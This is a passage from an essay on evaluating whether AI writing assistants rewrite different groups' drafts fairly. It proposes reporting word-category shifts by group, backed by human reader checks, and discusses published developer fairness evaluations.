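The results would be most useful if the developer reported them separately for grammar correction, polishing and fuller rewrites, with a confidence interval for the difference in shifts. The first test needs several hundred drafts per group to detect realistic differences, which is a modest expense for a large company, but human judgments cost more. A reward model like the one that predicted political stance could score most of the rewrites while people check a sample. The developer would first need to confirm that the model predicts readers'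 judgments equally well for each group's writing.

OpenAI already publishes something related to the second test. The bias section of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied three models in July, lists a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation". OpenAI uses this term for tests of whether a chatbot treats its users fairly, such as the study of names by Eloundou and colleagues. In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, OpenAI acknowledges that the study focused mainly on English and that other information about a user probably matters too.

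That method would not show whether a model removes more social words from one group's emails than from another's. It is unclear whether any developer regularly publishes how word categories shift for each group, or the results of human checks of rewritten drafts.

If a developer publishes only the word counts, it could improve them without preserving what the writer meant. The best protection against this is a check by readers who know how people in the writer's community express themselves, so a developer should cut these human checks from the report last.
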